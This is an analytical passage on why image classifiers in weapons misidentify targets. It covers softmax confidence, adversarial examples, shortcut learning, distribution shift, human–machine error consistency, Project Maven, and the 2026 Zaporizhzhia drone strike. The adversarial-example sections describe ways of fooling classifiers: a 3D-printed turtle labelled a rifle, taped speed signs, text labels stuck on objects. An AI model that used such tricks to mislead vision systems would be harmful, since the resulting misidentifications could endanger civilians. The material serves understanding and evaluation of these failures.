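A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue light. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, therefore contains about 150,000 numbers. The classifier is usually a neural network, which multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into more complex features, perhaps a long straight shape or a hand around a handle. The network learns these features in training rather than having programmers write them. Programmers supply a large number of labelled pictures, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the multipliers so that the correct label scores higher.

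From the last layer of features, the network computes one score for each label. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the only labels are "rifle" and "stick", and the boy's bat scores 2.1 for "rifle" and 1.4 for "stick". Then e^2.1 is about 8.2 and e^1.4 is about 4.1, so "rifle" gets 67 percent of the total and "stick" gets 33 percent. The classifier outputs "rifle" with a confidence score of 67 percent.

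A confidence of 67 percent does not necessarily mean that the classifier is right 67 percent of the time. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −4.0 and −4.7 also give 67 and 33 percent, even though such low scores may mean that the object looks little like either a rifle or a stick. Engineers can also multiply all the scores by a positive constant, which changes the confidence without changing the label. Tripling the boy's two scores would raise the confidence in "rifle" to 89 percent. To find out how often the classifier is right when its confidence is about 67 percent, someone has to collect many such cases and count the correct labels. The result holds only for conditions like those in which they collected the cases.

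Now suppose the designers never thought of sticks, and the only alternative to "rifle" is "umbrella", which scores −0.9. The confidence in "rifle" rises to 95 percent, although the picture and the rifle score are the same as before. A weapon allowed to fire only above 90 percent would have spared the boy when there was a label for sticks, but could now fire on him. A label for "other objects" would help only if its training pictures included things like bats.

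Some newer models make a missing label easier to add. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, compares a picture with written descriptions, so a user can add "baseball bat" by typing the words. Someone still has to think of adding that label before the model is given a picture of a boy with a bat.

### A line of nine pixels

Even a perfect classifier can tell a bat from a rifle only if the picture shows the difference. At a resolution of 10 centimetres per pixel, a bat about 85 centimetres long is a line of eight or nine pixels, and so is a short military rifle. Each is mostly thinner than one pixel, so the bat's taper disappears, and the rifle's grip and magazine take up a pixel or two at most. A person would struggle with the same picture too, because it doesn't show enough of the object. The person and the software might both base a guess on the scene instead, such as the way the boy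 carries the object or the street around him.

People's ability to recognise things can drop sharply as a picture gets worse. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most participants could no longer identify the object. At the last small step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average, compared with a drop of only 14 points for the computer programs of the time. A drone crew could therefore go from being nearly certain to guessing after a slight loss of picture quality.

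The researchers had chosen pictures at the point where people failed, so the experiment does not show that machines cope better with poor pictures. When others chose pictures at the point where a neural network failed, the network had a fairly large drop and people had a small one, so the result depended partly on whose failures the experimenters used to choose the pictures.

### Deliberate errors: the turtle and the school bus

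In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that slight changes to a picture could make a neural network label it completely wrongly. In their best-known example, the network labelled a school bus an ostrich. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini point out that the law of war protects school buses in normal use, so an error like this could be catastrophic. They add that a human operator "would never" make it.

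For a few years the danger seemed mostly theoretical, because the effect tended to disappear when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that it could survive both. They 3D-printed a turtle with a colour pattern altered to fool an image classifier, then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. They also printed a baseball, which the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised in 10.

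Writers on military AI often cite the turtle without describing the rest of the experiment. The same classifier always recognised a turtle with its normal colours. Athalye and colleagues had picked "rifle" at random from the list of labels, so the result is not evidence that the classifier was especially prone to mistaking objects for weapons. They also had full access to the classifier and could calculate which changes would mislead it. The experiment proves that someone can cause such an error, but it did not measure how often a classifier makes one when nobody is trying to mislead it, as in the case of the boy with the bat.

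However, an enemy might do something similar. Amoroso and colleagues warn that this kind of tampering could make autonomous weapons fire on their own side or on protected people and objects, and they want a human operator as a "fail-safe". They claim that no operator would be fooled by the altered bus. This is correct, but almost by definition, because the researchers designed the changes to affect a network while leaving the picture looking normal to people. Armies also fool people with deceptions designed for human eyes, such as camouflage and inflatable tanks.

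Engineers can train a network to resist such tampering, but this does not necessarily make it categorize pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared how confidently people and models assigned pictures to categories, and measured the models against how closely people agree with one another.

### Errors that nobody planned

Errors that nobody deliberately induced matter more in the case of the boy with the baseball bat. One common cause is shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right label in the training pictures. The ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, describes an experiment with a classifier for wolves and huskies. The researchers trained it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, it labelled the animal a wolf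 whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had made the classifier bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Too many of their subjects, graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, trusted it until they learned how it worked.

A weapon's classifier could learn a similar shortcut if most of its training pictures of rifles were taken in war zones and most of its pictures of sticks were taken in parks. It would then treat rubble as evidence of a rifle, and might mistake the boy's bat for one because he is walking through a contested town. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and so contain the same link between rifles and war zones.

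Surface texture can be another shortcut. Researchers test for it with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people chose one of the two, they went by the outline in 96 percent of cases. OpenCLIP, an openly available relative of CLIP, did so in 60 percent of cases, but two other large models did so in 87 and 99 percent. Reliance on texture is therefore a weakness of particular models and no longer of machine vision in general. If a weapon used a model that still relied on texture, the boy might be in more danger carrying a black metal bat than a wooden one.

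A simpler cause of error is that some objects are rare in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 rifles and 20 baseball bats. A program that called every one of them a rifle would be wrong about every bat but right 99.8 percent of the time, so training would do little to correct it, and it would score just as well on a test with the same mixture.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a classifier was trained on and those in which it is used. The correct labels stay the same, since a bat in a dust storm is still a bat, but the pictures look different. What counts as a shift depends on the training pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) explain in *LAION-C* that blur and visual noise used to be hard for networks trained on clean photographs. Recent models are trained on huge web collections that include many blurred and noisy pictures, so a good score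 on the old tests may only mean that the model was trained on similar pictures.

Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One rebuilt each picture out of smaller pictures, and another covered the object with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and 19 people. The people had two and a half seconds to look at each picture and received a bonus for good results. On three of the distortions, the best person and the best model did about equally well, and people did better than every model on the most extreme version of one of them. On the other three, which hid parts of the object or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, the best model did far better than the best person. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on distorted pictures.

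This weakens the objection that machines fail whenever conditions change. The comparison favours the machines, though, because it uses whichever of the 58 models did best in each condition, while an army has to choose one model before it knows what the conditions will be. The distortions are also very different from smoke, dust and camouflage netting.

The same study shows that training on the right pictures matters a great deal. One large model recognised 51 percent of objects redrawn as bent vertical lines. After further training on more than 336,000 pictures with all six distortions, it recognised 94 percent, and it still recognised 99 percent of undistorted pictures. The distorted pictures had therefore contained enough information to identify most of the objects. An army can also retrain a classifier once it has enough labelled pictures from the new battlefield, but it has few in the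 first days of a war, and even in an Air Force test conditions have changed enough to matter.

Vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, also make natural errors. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recognition errors became less common over the years in the older models it studied. In one of its examples, Google's newer Gemini described a scene containing a gun and mistook a lamp for a second one. This is the closest machine error described here to the bat scenario, because nobody had altered the lamp. A person might make the same mistake. The first gun may have made the model more likely to report a second, much as the soldiers in Kunar, expecting an attack, took a sickle for a weapon.

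Even correct labels would not prevent every mistake about a target. French retells the story of Michael Campbell, an American colonel in Somalia in 1992, whose unit had orders to destroy three tanks near a poor settlement. The turrets turned towards his troops, and his subordinates urged him to fire. Only Campbell doubted that the tanks were a threat. He hesitated, and children climbed out of the tanks, which their crews had abandoned during the night. A classifier that labelled the vehicles "tank" would have been right, but the label would not have shown that children were inside.

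### Measuring whether people and machines make the same errors

If machines make errors that no human would, they should fail on pictures that people find easy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a way to check this, called error consistency. It asks whether two observers are right and wrong about the same pictures. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on about 90 percent of pictures even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency removes this chance agreement:

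κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a soldier and a network each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, one would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, a chance agreement of 68 percent. In fact, both are wrong on 12. Each then has 8 further errors that the other avoids, which leaves 72 pictures that both get right. They agree on 84 pictures, so:

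κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret the values in between. When two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.5 is the agreement expected if the second copied half of the first one's answers and gave the rest independently.

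Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 networks trained on the same standard set of photographs. On 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, which people saw for a fifth of a second each, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, did no better. A network from 2012 scored 0.08, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors more like people's.

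The networks agreed far more with one another. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a κ of 0.71, and the highest of any pair was 0.79, between two networks with quite different designs. A second network of this generation would therefore have been a poor check on the first. An army that bought weapons from several makers could still have ended up with weapons that made the same errors.

These results are the best evidence for the critics' claim, but κ is an imperfect test of it because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person mistakes a rifle for a stick and a network mistakes it for an ostrich, κ counts this as agreement, although only the network's error is bizarre.

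A difference in accuracy can also make κ low. Suppose a network gets 95 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 75 right, and the person also fails on all five pictures that the network gets wrong. Their mistakes overlap as much as their accuracies allow, yet their agreement is 80 percent and their chance agreement is 72.5 percent, so κ is only 0.27. Klein and colleagues note that earlier comparisons often paired people with networks of very different accuracy, which lowered κ between them. They reanalysed the data from a later study of 52 networks and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but many of the reported differences between networks were too small to distinguish from chance.

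### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models come closer to people, at least on some pictures. Wolff and colleagues used a standard set of 17 tests with distorted, stylised or simplified pictures. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.43, while pairs made up of a person and one of three large models had values from 0.26 to 0.31. Blurring the pictures slightly before giving them to OpenCLIP raised its κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78 percent to 72 percent, the same as people's.

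The blurring probably worked because the people in these tests saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The eye and brain pass on little fine detail in that time, whereas the model had received all of it. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the amount of detail each had to work with. Wolff and colleagues also argue that a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people do not, and so will tend to make different errors. An army might therefore have to choose between the most accurate classifier and the most humanlike one.

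The most favourable result for machines comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models, including 23 commercial vision-language models, on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as a car, a bird or a knife. Ten people had classified the same silhouettes in an earlier study and averaged 72 percent correct. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those also matched the average agreement between two people (κ = 0.49). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first.

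| Pictures | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture (2020) | 0.33 | 0.07 for ResNet-50 |
| 17 kinds of altered picture (2026) | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.31, or 0.37 with blurring |
| Silhouettes (2026) | 0.49 | Up to 0.59, but about 0.38 for a typical accurate model |

The rows use different pictures, so they do not form a trend. In 2020 the gap was already smaller for silhouettes than for the other unusual pictures. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some newer models may have trained on them. With only 80 pictures, the margins of error are wide, and Athreya and Malladi describe the best models as level with people, not better. The instructions required the models to choose exactly one of 16 objects, which included neither a rifle nor a bat. The models had no option to answer "I can't tell", so this test also has the missing-label problem.

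Still, the model recognises objects from a black outline better than most people do, and it makes mistakes on the same outlines as they do. This undermines a common argument. French writes that a child who knows turtles only from cartoons can recognise a real one, and that current AI systems cannot do the same because they do not grasp "turtleness". That was a reasonable description of networks trained only on photographs, but it does not fit this model.

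Models also differ from people in other tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models on six sets of questions about charts and found that, on every set, the models' patterns of errors matched people's far less closely than people's matched each other's. Athreya and Malladi found that a model that groups colours as people do may not group objects as people do. A manufacturer's claim that its software "sees like a human" would need to be tested on the task in question, which in the boy's case is telling weapons from harmless objects at a distance.

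People do not all see alike either. Among the ten who classified the silhouettes, κ between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Critics who say that no human would make a certain error may be thinking of a typical human, but an army consists of many different people.

### Errors that only people make

People also make errors that no classifier would, and some of these are lapses. Geirhos and colleagues note that participants may make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment as they tire, and that the pictures they have just seen can influence their next answer. Wolff and colleagues add that when people have more time to look, most of their few remaining errors are random, such as a moment's inattention or a slip of the hand. A soldier who has seen three gunmen in a row might be readier to see a fourth. A classifier that judges each picture separately isn't influenced by the previous ones,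 although a vision-language model that receives several pictures in one conversation may be.

Other human errors come from the way attention and vision work. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The analysts who missed the child in the Kabul courtyard while watching a car and a man may have made the same kind of error. Software that searches every frame for people does not miss one person because it is focused on another. People also misjudge brightness. In an illusion by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, two squares of the same grey look very different because one seems to lie in shadow. A program that reads the pixel values finds them identical, though a neural network may learn some human illusions from the pictures and descriptions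 it is trained on.

A machine's consistency is a disadvantage when it is wrong. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked vision-language models to list the objects in the same picture several times and found that false reports tended to recur. On a scale from 0 (repeated answers are unrelated) to 1 (they are always the same), false reports scored from 0.23 to 0.93. When the models reviewed their own lists of items on computer screens, they confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, so the review did not improve the lists overall. More reasoning did not always help. On 20 screens, the default setting of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 added about 16 false items per screen and missed no fewer real ones.

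Having a weapon's software review its own identification would therefore be a poor safeguard. The helicopter crew in Afghanistan who recognised that two people digging were children had gained new information by moving to look from another angle. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that a second model was better at flagging errors than the first model's own review, but the two models still shared some of their tendency to err.

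A person may be a better second observer because people and machines fail on different pictures. In the worked example above, the soldier and the network were each wrong on 20 of the 100 pictures. With a κ of 0.5, both were wrong on 12, so the soldier could correct 8 of the network's errors. If κ were 0, both would be wrong on 4, and he could correct 16. A person can catch more of a machine's errors when they are errors people rarely make. An officer who saw the turtle, for example, would reject the label "rifle" at once.

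This works only if the officer looks at the picture and judges for himself. If he sees only the word "rifle" and a confidence score of 95 percent, he has nothing to judge by, and if the object is a line of nine pixels, looking at the picture will not help him much. French thinks that people may also find a machine's errors harder to guard against than familiar human ones, because they do not know what to expect. She argues that the kinds of errors matter as well as their number. A classifier that made fewer errors than soldiers overall, but regularly mistook farmers' tools for weapons, would shift the danger onto farmers. Testers would have to try it on pictures of farmers with tools to find this out, because its average error rate would not show it.

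## Target recognition in use: an Air Force test and the Zaporizhzhia drone

Armies rarely publish how often their target recognition software is right. One of the few public figures comes from a US Air Force general, who in 2021 described a program that was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. It had failed to recognise missiles from an unfamiliar angle. In July 2026 a Russian drone whose software apparently selected its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Unlike the Air Force program, the drone's software may have recognised its target correctly, because its developers had apparently trained it to attack propane tanks at petrol stations.

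### A missile seen from above

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test described by General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence and surveillance officer. An experimental program performed well when one sensor showed it a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so it is unclear from this result which change lowered the accuracy.

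The Air Force does not appear to have published the test. Defense One gives no name for the program, no number of pictures and no accuracy for the first sensor, so Simpson's statement is the only evidence for the 25 percent figure. It is also unclear what he counted as accurate. If the program only had to decide whether a picture contained a missile, and half of the pictures did, 25 percent would be worse than random guessing. The task was probably harder, such as marking the position of each missile or naming its type.

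Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. He said it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time, which probably means its average confidence score was about 90 percent. Of 100 labels with that score, about 10 should be wrong, but by his figures about 75 were. A weapon that needed a score of 85 percent to fire might have acted on most of them. Raising the threshold would help only if the wrong labels had lower scores than the right ones, and Simpson did not say whether they did. Software that overlooks a missile usually gives no score, so the high confidence suggests that at least some of the errors were false positives or wrong types.

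He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such software brittle, meaning that it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that software becomes brittle when its training data contain too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but an air force cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side whenever it likes. Developers increasingly supplement real pictures with artificial ones generated from them.

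Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test with a second sensor and did not mention a battlefield. He also gave no human result for comparison. An analyst who had only seen missiles from the side might also have missed many from above, but would probably have noticed that the pictures looked unfamiliar and been less confident. The team in Kabul, however, grew more confident while watching the wrong car.

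### Maven's tanks

Project Maven does have a published comparison with people. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which staff later used to prepare targets in Iran. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Kyiv Independent later cited, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. There is no snow figure for soldiers, who presumably also do worse in those conditions, so it would be unfair to compare Maven's 30 percent with their 84.

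If the percentages count only real tanks, as the wording suggests, they also leave out false positives. A program that called every vehicle a tank, including tractors and school buses, would identify tanks correctly 100 percent of the time. False positives are the errors that endanger the boy, and public figures for them are even rarer. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that long after the Americans started using Maven in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it searched.

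Suppose the software searches 50 square kilometres containing 20 tanks, finds 60 percent of them, and makes ten false detections per square kilometre. That gives 12 correct detections and 500 false ones, so only about one detection in 43 is right. The real proportion may have been very different, because the two rates could come from different versions of Maven. A person who checks the detections can discard the false ones, but a weapon that fired at every detection would attack all 500.

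No newer public comparison between Maven and soldiers seems to exist. Air Force Times repeated the 2024 figures in 2026, but called the tanks "objects" and the soldiers "human analysts". In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said Maven's team had found it hard to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. This is hard to reconcile with the precise figure of 84 percent for soldiers, unless somebody measured them later or in a separate exercise.

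The team also thought that such a comparison missed the point, because software can search far more territory than people can and then pass its finds to a person for checking. It can also be faster. During preparations for one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. Just before an attack, those 39 seconds could save the shepherd's life, even if the software is less accurate on average.

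Maven's early errors seem to confirm the critics' view of machines. In Somalia in 2017 its algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But during one raid the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

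An important member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Sharkey had claimed that machines make errors no human would make, and this was the reverse claim, with as little evidence. An algorithm that mistakes trees for people could plausibly mistake an American for an enemy, and on the 2024 figures Maven was worse than soldiers at identifying tanks.

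Manson's book also reports that Maven's models became less accurate in new countries. Models that were right 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for checking whether an attack had worked.

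The Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. Scores then began to recover. Li and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they retrained a model on distorted pictures. The time needed for retraining mattered more in Ukraine than in a laboratory, because it fell during the opening phase of an invasion, when an army most needs accurate identification.

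The Pentagon has tried to prepare earlier for a war over Taiwan. Since 2023 it has collected pictures of Chinese ships, and it has shown the most senior US officer an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

Ihor Matviyuk, a weapon maker in Ukraine whose company Aero Center builds partly autonomous drones, described a similar limit to Military Times in an article that Air Force Times carried in 2026. He said automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, so an operator always orders the final strike. His figure is an estimate from experience, not a test result, and he did not say how often the software picks a civilian.

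### Why the battlefield differs from the training data

The collapse in the Philippines is an example of distribution shift. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that war makes such shifts unavoidable. Developers build and test a system on a limited sample of data, and a battlefield always varies more than the sample. In an example from *Popular Science*, a camera trained in the glare of an American desert range might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning.

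An enemy can also create the difference on purpose. Researchers stuck tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. Others put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a program identified the apple as an iPod. Popular Science suggests that a robot clearing explosives might miss a bomb labelled "soccer ball". Fighters can try tricks like these without access to the software, which researchers needed to make the turtle that a classifier misidentified as a rifle.

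Training data can be missing or badly labeled before a system ever reaches the battlefield. When Maven's developers wanted to train software to find submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission. Volunteers from the armed forces labeled the early drone footage, but they were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. A classifier trained on bad labels will repeat their errors, and a test that uses the same labels will count those errors as correct.

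Holland Michel's title refers to failures that people can expect but can't describe in advance. If testing shows that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if testing never reveals that an infrared sensor can mistake the heat of several radiators for a group of people, they may learn of it only after the shooting. The Air Force test showed engineers that they needed to train the program on views from above, but not which other unfamiliar conditions would cause it to fail.

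A successful demonstration can be equally uninformative. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The algorithm may have been able to distinguish vehicles as claimed, but that ability would not have protected the person it marked as a target.

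The mistake can also spread to people who never see the original data. Holland Michel imagines a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports a low probability of civilians in an area. Soldiers who rely on the report have no reason to doubt it and may have no time to check it. The people who reviewed the Minab target were in a similar position, since they all relied on one old database entry.

In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" because their failures are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable. This goes too far, because people also fail in ways nobody foresees. The soldiers in Kunar would not have learned from any training manual that girls might take off their headscarves to carry grass. His argument is stronger as a warning about testing. A good score measures how the software performs in the conditions tested, and those conditions may not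 last, partly because the enemy can change them.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, about 14 kilometres from the front line. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. On the way, a small onboard computer matched the camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. Close to the station, the software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

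The drone never reached them because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The account depends on several pieces of evidence, and most of them have another possible explanation.

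| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas on the drones | Ukrainian investigators | A fixed route, or steering through a fibre-optic cable |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | The regional governor and air-defence officers | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Nvidia, from photographs of wreckage | Navigation by landmarks |
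| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian investigators | Navigation by landmarks |
| Code for recognising types of target, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian investigators | Little, if the code came from this drone |

The Times acknowledges that a missing antenna proves nothing by itself. A drone without one could be following a fixed route with the kind of autopilot that aircraft have used for decades, but it would not need an Nvidia chip to do so, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the article. The chip does not settle whether the drone selects targets, because a drone that navigates by comparing pictures of the ground also needs a capable computer. Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. The module costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers, although Nvidia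 does not sell it in Russia.

The code is therefore the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer's memory was not encrypted, so they could read which objects the drone was meant to recognise and attack. If they are right, and the drone had no link to an operator, no person could have confirmed the final target. But the public has only the officials' description of the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the two drones shown to journalists came from earlier attacks.

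Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that Western chips reach Russian weapons. Nvidia's confirmation is independent, but it establishes only that the computer in the photographs was a Jetson Orin. Autonomy is the most likely explanation, and the case for it would be much stronger if outside experts could examine the code and the wreckage from 6 July. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

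### Ukraine's own tests

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times in late July that Ukraine had tested a similar, fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Nobody appears to have verified this independently. If the drones sent back no video, Ukraine would have needed satellites, other drones or people on the ground to find out who was near the targets.

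An earlier Ukrainian test may have killed soldiers. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays a June 2026 New Scientist report in which the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from about two years before. Ten small drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a mode in which they found and attacked targets without any link to a person. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the targets had included a couple of soldiers and a truck. He did not supervise the test, and there is no recording of the attacks.

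He said that whatever the drones saw there would be killed. By that description, the only safeguard for civilians was the operators' expectation that none would be in the area. A boy who wandered in would have been in danger whether or not he was carrying a bat, and whether or not the drones mistook it for a rifle.

### A civilian target, possibly recognised correctly

The attack in Zaporizhzhia also differs from the bat scenario. If the Ukrainian account is correct, people chose a petrol station as the target and trained software to find propane tanks, and the software may well have found one. Local air-defence officials say Russia's autonomous drones have been aiming at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. They do not know why Russia chose these targets for its tests. If the station had no military use, people made the unlawful choice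 before the launch. Of the ways to kill the boy described at the beginning, this is closest to the soldier who knows the boy is a civilian and shoots him anyway.

The three people died when the drone hit a wall, apparently because it failed to steer around an obstacle. The software may also have mistaken something on the building for a tank, but nobody has published what it detected in the last seconds of flight. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the developers had trained the software in virtual reality, and real tanks may look different from simulated ones. But even a perfect classifier would have guided the drone to a store of gas at a civilian petrol station, where an explosion might have killed more people.

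How much the software contributed to the deaths is also uncertain. A drone with fixed coordinates and no target recognition could have attacked the same station and might have hit the same wall. A human pilot might have steered round the building and hit the tanks, or might have seen Bubynets running and turned away. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, stresses that a pilot can hesitate at the last moment and doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. His argument is about restraint, like the one drawn from the Rangers who spared the young goatherd. It also depends on the pilot being willing to disobey, since he too would have had orders to attack the station.

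Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that armies should have to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what it will hit. The drone had a camera and a computer that could, in principle, have detected people and called off the attack. Similar classifiers can learn the category "person", and their owners can train them to protect civilians or to find them. No published finding indicates that the developers programmed the drone to spare people, and anyone who sends a weapon to a petrol station has little reason to do so.

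A test of the drone's accuracy would therefore be a misleading measure of its danger. Testers would count a direct hit on the propane tanks as a correct identification, even though the tanks are a civilian object. People in Zaporizhzhia have begun stretching plastic sheeting at an angle over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' software. If this works, testers would count each missed tank as a false negative.

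## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews have worked with automated weapons for decades, and some of their best-known mistakes came from misreporting correct computer data or trusting incorrect data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that shot down the Tornado had believed the computer's incorrect identification of the aircraft.

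### Iran Air 655: a climbing aircraft reported as descending

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that can track many ships and aircraft at once. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the airliner's seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian military aircraft, the Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats. After one of its guns jammed, the ship turned to keep the other pointing at the boats, so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks in the room where the crew followed the battle on screens. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to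 Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an assault around the 4th of July holiday.
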